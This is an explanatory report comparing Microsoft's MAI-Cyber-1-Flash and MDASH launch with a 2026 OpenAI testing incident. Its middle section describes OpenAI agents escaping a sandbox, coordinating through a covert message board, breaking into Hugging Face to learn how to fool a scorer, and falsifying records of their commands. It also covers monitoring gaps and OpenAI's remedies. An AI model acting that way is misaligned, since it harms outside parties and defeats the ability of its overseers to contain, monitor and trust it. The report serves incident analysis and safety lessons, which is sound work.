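# Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash launch compared with OpenAI's cyber models

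## What did Microsoft launch, and what did TechRadar ask about it?

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the first AI model for computer security that it had trained itself. At the same event in San Francisco it presented Project Perception, a system of AI agents that look for weaknesses in an organisation's computers, judge which ones matter and repair them. According to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), the repairs can include writing and installing software fixes. The new model works inside MDASH, which Microsoft had announced in May as a tool for finding flaws in code.

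Six days before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had reported the break-in the week before without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its models had been trying to get the answers to the test.

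In the headline of *Microsoft introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model*, published by the technology news site TechRadar on 30 July, Rahim Amir (2026) asked of Microsoft, "can it avoid making the same mistakes OpenAI made?"

### Vulnerabilities, agents and tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not want, such as crash, reveal data or run an intruder's commands. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), the post that introduced MDASH, describes one in the part of Windows that sets up encrypted network connections. When a message arrived in fragments, the service reassembled it and copied its record. The copy included the address of a sixteen-byte block of memory but not the block itself, so both records pointed to the same block. When the service finished with the records, it released the block twice, once for each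 record. Releasing memory twice corrupts the data a program uses to manage its memory, and an attacker can sometimes use that corruption to take control of the program. On machines set up to accept such connections, an attacker could trigger the flaw with two packets and no password. The faulty logic was spread across six source files, so nobody could have found it by reading only one of them.

A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Microsoft patched this one in its monthly batch of fixes in April 2026. But a patch protects a machine only once it is installed, and attackers exploit the delay. A zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, is worse for defenders because the maker has had no chance to patch it. OpenAI's models found and used one to escape their test environment.

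An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. A chatbot can point to a suspicious line of code, but an agent can also run the program, feed it a malformed file, read the error message and try again with a different file.

Agents of this kind need a harness, which is the software around one or more models that gives them tools, divides the work and checks the results. MDASH, short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness", runs more than 100 agents. Some read code and report suspected flaws, others argue for and against each suspicion, and a third group tries to trigger the flaw. Microsoft concluded in May that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". A score for MDASH therefore measures the harness and its models together, not any one model alone. The TechRadar headline confuses the harness with the model when it calls MAI-Cyber-1-Flash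 "agent-powered", because MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is one of the models that power the agents.

Triggering flaws for real is risky, so engineers do it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate what runs inside it from other systems. Software under test often has to fetch other software to run, so the sandbox's builders allow some outside connections. Each connection is a possible way out, and OpenAI's models got out through one.

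A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems. Two benchmarks matter for the comparison between Microsoft and OpenAI. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an AI system must reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone may read. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was running ExploitGym when its models broke out. The models inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions.

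The two benchmarks measure closely related skills. To show that a flaw is real, a defender builds an input that triggers it, and engineers use that input to check that their patch works. An attacker can use the same input as the first stage of a break-in. Such skills are called "dual-use". Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026), which sets out the model's purpose and limits, acknowledges that finding and confirming vulnerabilities is "critical for defenders, but dangerous in the hands of cybercriminals". Microsoft says it trained the model to carry out defensive tasks such as patching bugs and not offensive ones such as deploying malware. Training can separate those tasks, but it is hard to see how it could separate defensive from offensive requests to find and prove a flaw, since the work is the same whoever asks for it. Microsoft therefore also limits who may use the model.

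Dual use also complicates testing, because a developer has to remove a model's usual restraints to learn the worst it could do. In July, OpenAI tested models that would refuse fewer hacking requests than usual, without the filters that block such requests in its public products, so safety depended heavily on the sandbox.

### The argument in the TechRadar article

Amir's article is a news report that also makes an argument in three steps. The first concerns testing. Microsoft says it tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in full network isolation, which Amir presents as a precaution that OpenAI did not take. His description matches the model card, where Microsoft states that its benchmark machines had no access to the public internet, outside services or production systems, which run a company's daily business. OpenAI had also isolated its test environment, but it allowed one connection, to an internal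 server that supplied software packages. Since one connection was enough in July, Amir has a fair point, though it rests on Microsoft's account of its own laboratory.

His second step concerns what happens after testing, which he considers the harder problem. Perception is designed to repair customers' live networks, so it can't be made safe by isolating it in a sandbox. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, the post that launched Perception, describes a layer of "actuators" that turn the agents' decisions into changes on real machines. Red agents look for paths an attacker could take, blue agents decide which are serious, and green agents fix them. United Nations University (2026) gives configuration changes and response workflows as examples of what the green agents may propose or carry out.

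Strictly speaking, OpenAI did not make this mistake. Its models reached other people's systems by breaking OpenAI's rules, whereas Perception's agents enter a customer's systems with the customer's permission. The comparison still has some force, because a system with permission to make changes can do harm through a wrong judgement, without escaping from anything. Microsoft's reply at launch was that Perception works "at machine speed while keeping humans firmly in control". Those two aims are in tension. If a person has to approve every change, the system can go no faster than that person, and if nobody has to, "control" means something weaker, such as the ability to undo a change afterwards. The phrase alone does not show how much human approval Microsoft requires.

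Amir's third point is that lacking these models can also be dangerous. OpenAI and Microsoft both restrict their security models to vetted customers to keep the models from attackers. Amir objects that the restrictions failed the one defender that urgently needed help, Hugging Face. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, with an intruder in its systems, fell back on a Chinese model running on its own machines. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security workers, only after the intrusion. Microsoft's rules would not obviously have helped it more, because MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is open only to selected MDASH customers that Microsoft has reviewed and approved, and a company under attack would have to wait for that approval.

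This is a single case, and the evidence from it is mixed. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun to reconstruct it with open models, by the time the two companies' teams made contact. The case shows that vetting can come too late for a defender in an emergency, but not how many attackers the same vetting keeps out. Without some idea of that number, nobody can say whether the restrictions are too tight.

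Microsoft could therefore do well on one of Amir's points and badly on another. Keeping a model away from networks and strangers lowers the risk of escape or misuse, but applying the same caution to customers causes the trouble that Hugging Face had. Amir does not weigh these points against each other or answer the question in his headline.

He does note that the performance figures in the announcement are Microsoft's own. Two weeks later, the company updated its launch post, *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026), to clarify that its headline CyberGym score of 96% counted a crash from any flaw, even if it wasn't the one listed in the task.

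### Timeline, May to November 2026

Amir was writing early. Perception was not yet open to the public, and OpenAI's investigation still had weeks to run.

- 12 May: Microsoft announces MDASH and reports that it has helped researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows. A small set of customers tests it in a private preview.
- 2 June: At Build, its conference for developers, Microsoft opens a wider preview and connects MDASH to its security product Defender, according to Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times*.
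- Week of 13 July: Hugging Face reports that an AI agent of unknown origin has broken into its systems.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible.
- 27 July: Microsoft announces MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and Project Perception.
- 30 July: TechRadar publishes Amir's article.
- 3 August: Project Perception enters public preview.
- 13 August: Microsoft clarifies its CyberGym scores.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes a follow-up, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that it had kept for internal use.
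- 17 November: Microsoft announces a successor model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, at its Ignite conference.

Europa Press' *Microsoft presenta su nueva familia de modelos MAI* (2026) reported that the successor was one of seven new Microsoft models that week. The fullest description is in TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry and so a weaker source than Microsoft's own documents. According to the directory, Microsoft will offer the model only inside its own security products, and from mid-December it will automatically replace the existing Microsoft model in MDASH for eligible customers. By then, the model that prompted Amir's question will have been in service for less than five months.

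Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reported on 18 November that four blue agents and the Recon Agent in Perception had become generally available, while integrations and a vulnerability shielding feature remained in preview.

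## What went wrong in OpenAI's tests?

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn how well its models could attack software, so it could decide what safeguards they would need. Because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters.

The July incident involved two models. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July, OpenAI said the second model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release, although "pre-release" had suggested a product on its way to customers. It had since deactivated and encrypted the prototype. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI added that the prototype was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had been trained for persistence and teamwork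 between agents, and that only a few staff used it.

### The break-in and its discovery

Amir wrote that the sandbox had one route out, a service for fetching software packages. The agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, mostly over a weekend. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

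Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the unknown attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July investigators linked this activity to the break-in at Hugging Face. They had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day.

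OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the incident. They had also got deep into OpenAI's own research systems, where, according to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The sandbox failed to contain the models, nobody watched the tests closely enough, staff did not act firmly on earlier warnings, and the models behaved badly once they could.

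### Containment

The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it did neither. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but they all used the same package service, and some found that they could leave messages there for others to read. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. When one agent discovered a weakness, hundreds could soon use it, so the sandbox had to contain a group much stronger than the single model it was meant to hold.

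OpenAI says in its defence that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about, not even the maker of the package software. That excuses missing a particular flaw, but it is a weaker excuse for a design in which the failure of one shared service could put the agents online. OpenAI now accepts this, and lists among its lessons that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

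After the agents took over the package service and overloaded it, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through another route. OpenAI removed the service from that research environment only after the incident.

### Monitoring

OpenAI already had a tool suited to the problem. Its models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and OpenAI uses other software to scan that text for signs of trouble. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI said it had applied this monitoring to many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not to the tests in which the incident happened.

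OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even without those improvements, a working monitor is unlikely to have missed all of it for days.

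OpenAI's statement of 21 July made the company look more watchful than it had been. Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face, it said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, took this to mean that OpenAI had detected the attack and then told Hugging Face. But according to the August account, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The alert on 19 July concerned what the agents were doing inside OpenAI. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

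### The earlier warnings

The problems had begun two months earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents accessing the internet, which they should not have been able to do.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test, which continued until the package service failed on 4 July.

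After a second alert on 5 July, responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. This time OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's maker. But it treated the episode as a security problem to fix. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not understand that agents were communicating with one another or why that mattered, although other employees had seen the message board weeks earlier. Two days later OpenAI resumed the tests without the monitoring that might have caught what happened next.

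This seems the hardest of OpenAI's own failures to excuse. Nobody can block an unknown flaw, but by 7 July OpenAI's staff had between them seen unauthorised internet access, unauthorised communication and a takeover of the service that connected the sandbox to the outside. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

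OpenAI may have had an even earlier warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 29 September that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release models on time, and the workers said that no new security measures followed. The newspaper had seen the messages, but its account of what followed relies on employees it did not name. If the account is right, OpenAI knowingly left the gap in monitoring because of time pressure.

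### What the models did

The best evidence on the models' conduct comes from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that study the risks of AI systems. At OpenAI's invitation, three investigators spent six days at its offices. They worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

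METR and Redwood also corrected the common account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. This was partly right, since some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks. But METR and Redwood found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the required answers. From the published paper on ExploitGym, they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got each answer and reject any obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The scorer OpenAI was using did not check how answers were obtained, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

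The agents' chains of thought show little sign that they wanted to do damage, but they also do not suggest that the agents mistook the attack for part of the job. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quoted one agent that noted that the attack was outside its assignment and then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An early report by Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents did not know they were doing something wrong. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who had worked on Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part, but investigators found only a handful that even considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

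Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though every case they saw was a small trial. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the same title that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. He estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, which leaves the research prototype responsible for nearly all of it.

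Much of this conduct results from choices OpenAI made. It trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If a shortcut earns the reward, training strengthens it too, a problem known as reward hacking. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

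OpenAI's test encouraged a persistent model to cheat by giving it problems that it perhaps could not solve, a very large compute budget and no good way to give up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those 198 may have no solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The investigators acknowledged limits to their review. They had so much text to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which was largely the week from 7 to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments.

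The review also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company handled the warnings or whether its remedies were adequate. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but most public information about containment, monitoring and the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

### A failure of testing, not of a release

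The incident happened in an internal OpenAI test. The model mainly responsible was never for sale, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part lacked protections that customers' copies have. Amir's headline set OpenAI's "mistakes" beside the launch of a Microsoft product, so someone who read only the headline could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had sold a security tool that went out of control.

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran these preliminary experiments itself, and a hundredfold reduction does not eliminate the attacks, but the results suggest that the July incident is a poor guide to what OpenAI's customers should expect.

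A failure in testing is no less serious than a failure in a product. Customers choose to use a product and can read its terms, but Hugging Face had not agreed to anything. OpenAI had also put its strongest protections around the models it sold, and fewer around a more dangerous set-up in its own laboratory. A company could repeat that mistake without releasing a bad product.

### How the two companies read it

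OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. The company later came to see the break-in as one result of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want. OpenAI therefore has to change how it trains its models as well as improve its security, because a misaligned model may look for a way around any safeguard. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

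Hugging Face drew a different lesson. Before it knew who the attacker was, it said that a threat the industry had long forecast had arrived. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, because commercial models had blocked its requests for help. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

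Each reading suits the company that holds it. Hugging Face's business is sharing models openly, while OpenAI used its July statement to encourage defenders to apply for its own vetted programme. Both readings could still be right, because Hugging Face was talking mostly about how to survive an attack and OpenAI about how to avoid causing one.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first measures, on 20 July, were to block ExploitGym from running and cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work involving the prototype's family of models, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios reported that the release of OpenAI's next model, Astra, was also delayed.

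The longer plan answers each of the four failures:

- **Containment:** High-risk tests must run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the internet beyond a tightly controlled cache.
- **Monitoring:** OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test.
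- **Warnings:** New rules are to settle who must hear about a worrying sign, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.
- **Conduct:** Training is to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely, instead of trying ever riskier ways to finish it.

In the most telling change, OpenAI now expects staff to pause work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule would probably have led staff to pause it, provided they had rated the alert as severe.

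Someone other than OpenAI should judge whether the changes work, and METR has asked for more scope to make such judgments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

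OpenAI's relations with its outside reviewers have since come into dispute. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

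## How does MAI-Cyber-1-Flash work, and why does it still need an OpenAI model?

The July incident involved general-purpose models that were among the most capable OpenAI had. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a small, specialized model that Microsoft built to do the routine part of searching code for flaws cheaply. MDASH sends the hardest tasks to GPT-5.4, an older general-purpose OpenAI model that was not involved in the incident.

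### Size and running cost

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with more of them is usually more capable and costs more to run. Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), reports that the new model has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion at a time.

It can do this because it is a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Like other language models, it processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of words or code. A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The division of labour among the experts develops during training, and nobody assigns them subjects such as networking or memory errors, as the name might suggest.

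Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, so MAI-Cyber-1-Flash needs about 10 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need about 274 billion. The design does not save memory, because the router might select any block next and the machine has to keep all 137 billion parameters ready. The model card's description, "a 5B parameter model", is therefore a fair guide to the computation per token but not to the hardware required. The model does not need the newest chips, though. Microsoft AI's chief executive, Suleyman (2026), wrote in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that Microsoft runs it on H100s, an older generation of Nvidia chips.

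The model can process up to 256,000 tokens at once (its context window), which is roughly 25,000 lines of code at about ten tokens a line. Large programs have millions of lines, so MDASH has to select which parts to give the model.

### Where the model came from

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a security version of an existing coding model, although ITPro's *It delivers world-class performance at 50 percent of the cost* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing it as "built ground up" to find difficult vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) traces the model to MAI-Code-1-Flash, which came from MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model. MAI-Thinking-1 has one trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

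According to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), the coding model started from a checkpoint of MAI-Thinking-1, a copy saved partway through training. Microsoft then trained it on about two million synthetic tasks, followed by reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 practice environments. Further training does not by itself shrink a model from a trillion parameters to 137 billion, and the card does not explain how Microsoft did that.

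This training reduced the number of tokens the coding model uses, which affects cost as much as the price per token does. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs, the model solved 71.6% of tasks using an average of 10,800 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, solved 66.6% using 27,300. Microsoft ran both models in its own harness.

To turn the coding model into a security model, Microsoft added training tasks that match the work of MDASH: preparing a collection of code, scanning it, writing an input that proves a flaw, and patching the flaw. It also used reinforcement learning in environments where the code runs. This suits security work because software can check whether an input crashes a program and whether a patch stops the crash. Taesoo Kim, who leads the research behind MDASH, said in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that his team also supplied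 records of past scans of Microsoft's internal projects.

Microsoft also used models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to label and sort training data for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and to write plain descriptions of public code. Suleyman and Gallot wrote that Microsoft built the MAI-Thinking-1 line "from scratch, in-house". That may well be true of the models themselves, but OpenAI's models helped prepare the training data for this one.

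### One flaw's path through MDASH

Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), a June analysis of how MDASH had improved and where it still failed, describes a case from CyberGym. It involved a "use-after-free" flaw, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. The case predates MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, but the new model joined the same stages.

MDASH first indexes the code files, works out which functions call which others, and looks for places where outside input enters the program. Conventional analysis software does part of this, because it is much faster and cheaper than having a language model read every line. Specialised agents then scan the code, each looking for one kind of flaw, because Kim's team had found that an agent misses things when it has too many kinds to look for. A general agent also runs on every scan. Kim said it catches more than half of all the bugs,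 though mostly the shallow ones.

In the CyberGym case, the scan found the right flaw but described it only as a "risk if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The report then went to the debating agents for validation. In this stage, one agent acts as a developer defending the code and another as an attacker looking for a way in. If they cannot agree, a vote decides, and MDASH marks the finding as less certain so that later stages examine it more closely. In this case, the agents could not find a way for the program to free the memory, so they wrongly rejected the report as a false alarm.

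When Microsoft ran the case again with newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 named the line and the function that freed the memory, which gave the validating agents something they could check. A real flaw can therefore be lost at validation if the agent that found it described it badly.

The system merges duplicates among the reports that survive the debate. In the proving stage, an agent then tries to trigger each flaw, for example with a PDF file that crashes a PDF reader. For some kinds of software, engineers add plug-ins with knowledge that a general model lacks. One plug-in contains the layout of a Windows logging component's log files, so the agent can build a file the component will accept.

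Triage and patching come last. In June, Microsoft (2026) said its Defender product adds facts about the software in use, such as whether it faces the internet or handles sensitive data, to help staff decide what to fix first. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, can then write a fix and check it. Developers see the findings where they review other code changes.

### What GPT-5.4 does

The model card lists discovery, validation, triage and patching among the jobs MAI-Cyber-1-Flash can cover, but not proving, although the model trained on it. In June, MDASH missed 52 CyberGym tasks, 34 of them at the proving stage, 10 at validation and 8 at scanning. GPT-5.4 therefore probably does much of the difficult proving, especially as MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone scored zero on ExploitGym. This is an inference, because neither the announcement nor the model card explains how MDASH decides which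 tasks are hard.

One of those 52 hard tasks involved software that decodes audio, and triggering the flaw seemed to require a deep understanding of the audio format. GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, got round this by adding code to the program to expose one internal value, then repeatedly altering the input until the value passed 128. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working input for this task.

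Overall, though, the three models were close. Microsoft used each one for the proving stage on the 52 missed tasks, with newer OpenAI models handling the earlier stages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 19, GPT-5.5 solved 21 and GPT-5.5-Cyber solved 23. Microsoft warned against concluding from so few tasks that OpenAI's models were consistently better. It also did not report rerunning the original models, which might have solved a few of the tasks by luck on a second try.

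These results suggest that MDASH needs a strong general model for its hardest tasks, but not necessarily one from OpenAI. Microsoft probably had no model of its own as strong as OpenAI's. Microsoft AI ranked MAI-Thinking-1 among the strongest models "of similar size", which is a weaker claim than matching the best models of any size.

A second model may also provide an independent check. Microsoft explained in May that MDASH used different models partly because their disagreements are informative, and that a reported flaw is more credible if another model cannot refute it. A single model on both sides of the debate would probably miss the same things twice. If MAI-Cyber-1-Flash now does most of the scanning and most of the validating, MDASH may have lost some of that protection. Microsoft has not shown how often the two sides of a debate use different models.

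### How much of the work does the small model do?

Microsoft has given three figures.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | Suleyman and Gallot | Tasks that Microsoft designed the model to handle |
| About 95% | David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, to Axios | "Work", with no unit given |
| 80% | Microsoft, in the model card | Existing models in MDASH that Microsoft replaced for its CyberGym test |

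The first figure is a design goal and an upper limit, so the real share in a given scan could be lower. The last figure is hard to take literally, because the announcement lists three OpenAI models in MDASH's previous line-up, and 80% of three isn't a whole number. Perhaps Microsoft counted the agents that switched to the new model.

All three figures could be true at once. If 80 of every 100 agents use the small model and run most often, they could handle 90% of the tasks and 95% of the tokens. But none of the figures gives the small model's share of the cost, which customers would want to know.

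### Half the cost of what?

Microsoft advertised "world-class security at half the cost" in the announcement's subtitle and compared the system with "leading models" in the first paragraph. Further down, Suleyman and Gallot give a more exact baseline, the best version of MDASH then on offer, which combined GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. Two days later, Suleyman wrote that the system beat Anthropic's Mythos "at 50% of the cost", which a reader could take to mean half the cost of Mythos. Quartz (2026) reported the claim using the MDASH baseline, the only one that specifies what Microsoft compared.

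A simple illustration with invented prices shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a task costs 1 unit on the large model and 0.1 on the small one, and the small model takes 90% of tasks. The average cost per task is then:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

The combined system would cost 19% as much as the large model alone, a saving of 81%. But Microsoft did not compare its system with GPT-5.4 alone. The old version already included GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper model. Suppose a cheaper model had been taking the same 90% of tasks at 0.3 units each:

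0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37

The same system could save 81% or about half, depending on the baseline, since 0.19 is about half of 0.37. This makes Microsoft's claim plausible, but these prices aren't evidence for it because they were chosen to show that it could be true.

The illustration also treats all tasks as equally large, but hard ones probably take more tokens. If each hard task used five times as much computing as an easy one, the combined system would cost 42% as much as the large model alone, instead of 19%. GPT-5.4 would account for about 85% of the spending while doing a tenth of the tasks. Making the small model cheaper would then save little, and the total cost would depend mainly on how often MDASH called GPT-5.4.

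To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many tasks and tokens went to each model before and after the change, and what each model cost to run. Microsoft's announcement gave none of these figures and didn't make clear whether the saving is in Microsoft's own costs or in the customer's price. CircleID's *Microsoft Launches AI Cybersecurity Model to Boost MDASH Performance and Cut Costs* also noted that the company had not fully disclosed its calculations. LLMReference's *MAI-Code-1-Flash on Microsoft Foundry*, a third-party listing, puts the parent model at $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, but the security version may be priced differently. In September, according to MeriTalk, Microsoft said its newest MAI model "is expected to" cut the cost of a scan by roughly half, which sounds more like a forecast than a measurement.

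A cheaper scan is also less useful if it misses more vulnerabilities, but the evidence here favours Microsoft. MDASH scored 96.5% on CyberGym in June without the new model, and almost the same with it. The new model therefore reduced the cost while roughly maintaining the score. The model card reports a large improvement, but it uses MDASH's May result as its baseline.

### Supplier, customer and rival

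Microsoft's system, MDASH, contains an OpenAI model, and the version it replaced ran on three, although TechRadar framed its question as if the two companies had separate technology. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* mentioned this dependence in its headline. Microsoft's chart of CyberGym scores compares MDASH with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both sides of the comparison use OpenAI technology.

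Microsoft also sells GPT-5.4 to customers of Azure, its cloud service. According to *Executive Summary*, an unsigned analysis of Azure and therefore a weak source, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has a licence to its technology until 2032. According to the same analysis, Azure's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models ended in April 2026. If those figures are right, Microsoft profits from OpenAI's success while training models to replace OpenAI's in its own products.

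A customer who chose MDASH to avoid OpenAI after the July incident would therefore still be using an OpenAI model. Microsoft is responsible for the sandbox, the monitoring and the response to warnings inside MDASH, all of which were OpenAI's responsibility in July, so the customer would not necessarily inherit OpenAI's mistakes. But any bad behavior that GPT-5.4 learned in training would still be present in MDASH.

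### Nadella's case for changing models

Nadella presented the mix of suppliers as an advantage. In an X post quoted by GeekWire, he credited the lower cost to building "the harness, context/signals, and action space separate from one model family". The context and signals are what Microsoft knows about a customer's systems and current threats, and the action space is what the agents can do. Keeping all of these outside the model lets Microsoft give each task to the cheapest model that does it well, and switch when a better one appears. Four days before the launch, ITPro reported, Nadella had set out a wider strategy of helping customers rely less on the most expensive models.

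Suleyman also argued that every model in a product should be replaceable, because a security incident, a business dispute or a geopolitical change might suddenly make any model unavailable. He did not mention OpenAI, but he was writing eight days after OpenAI disclosed the July incident.

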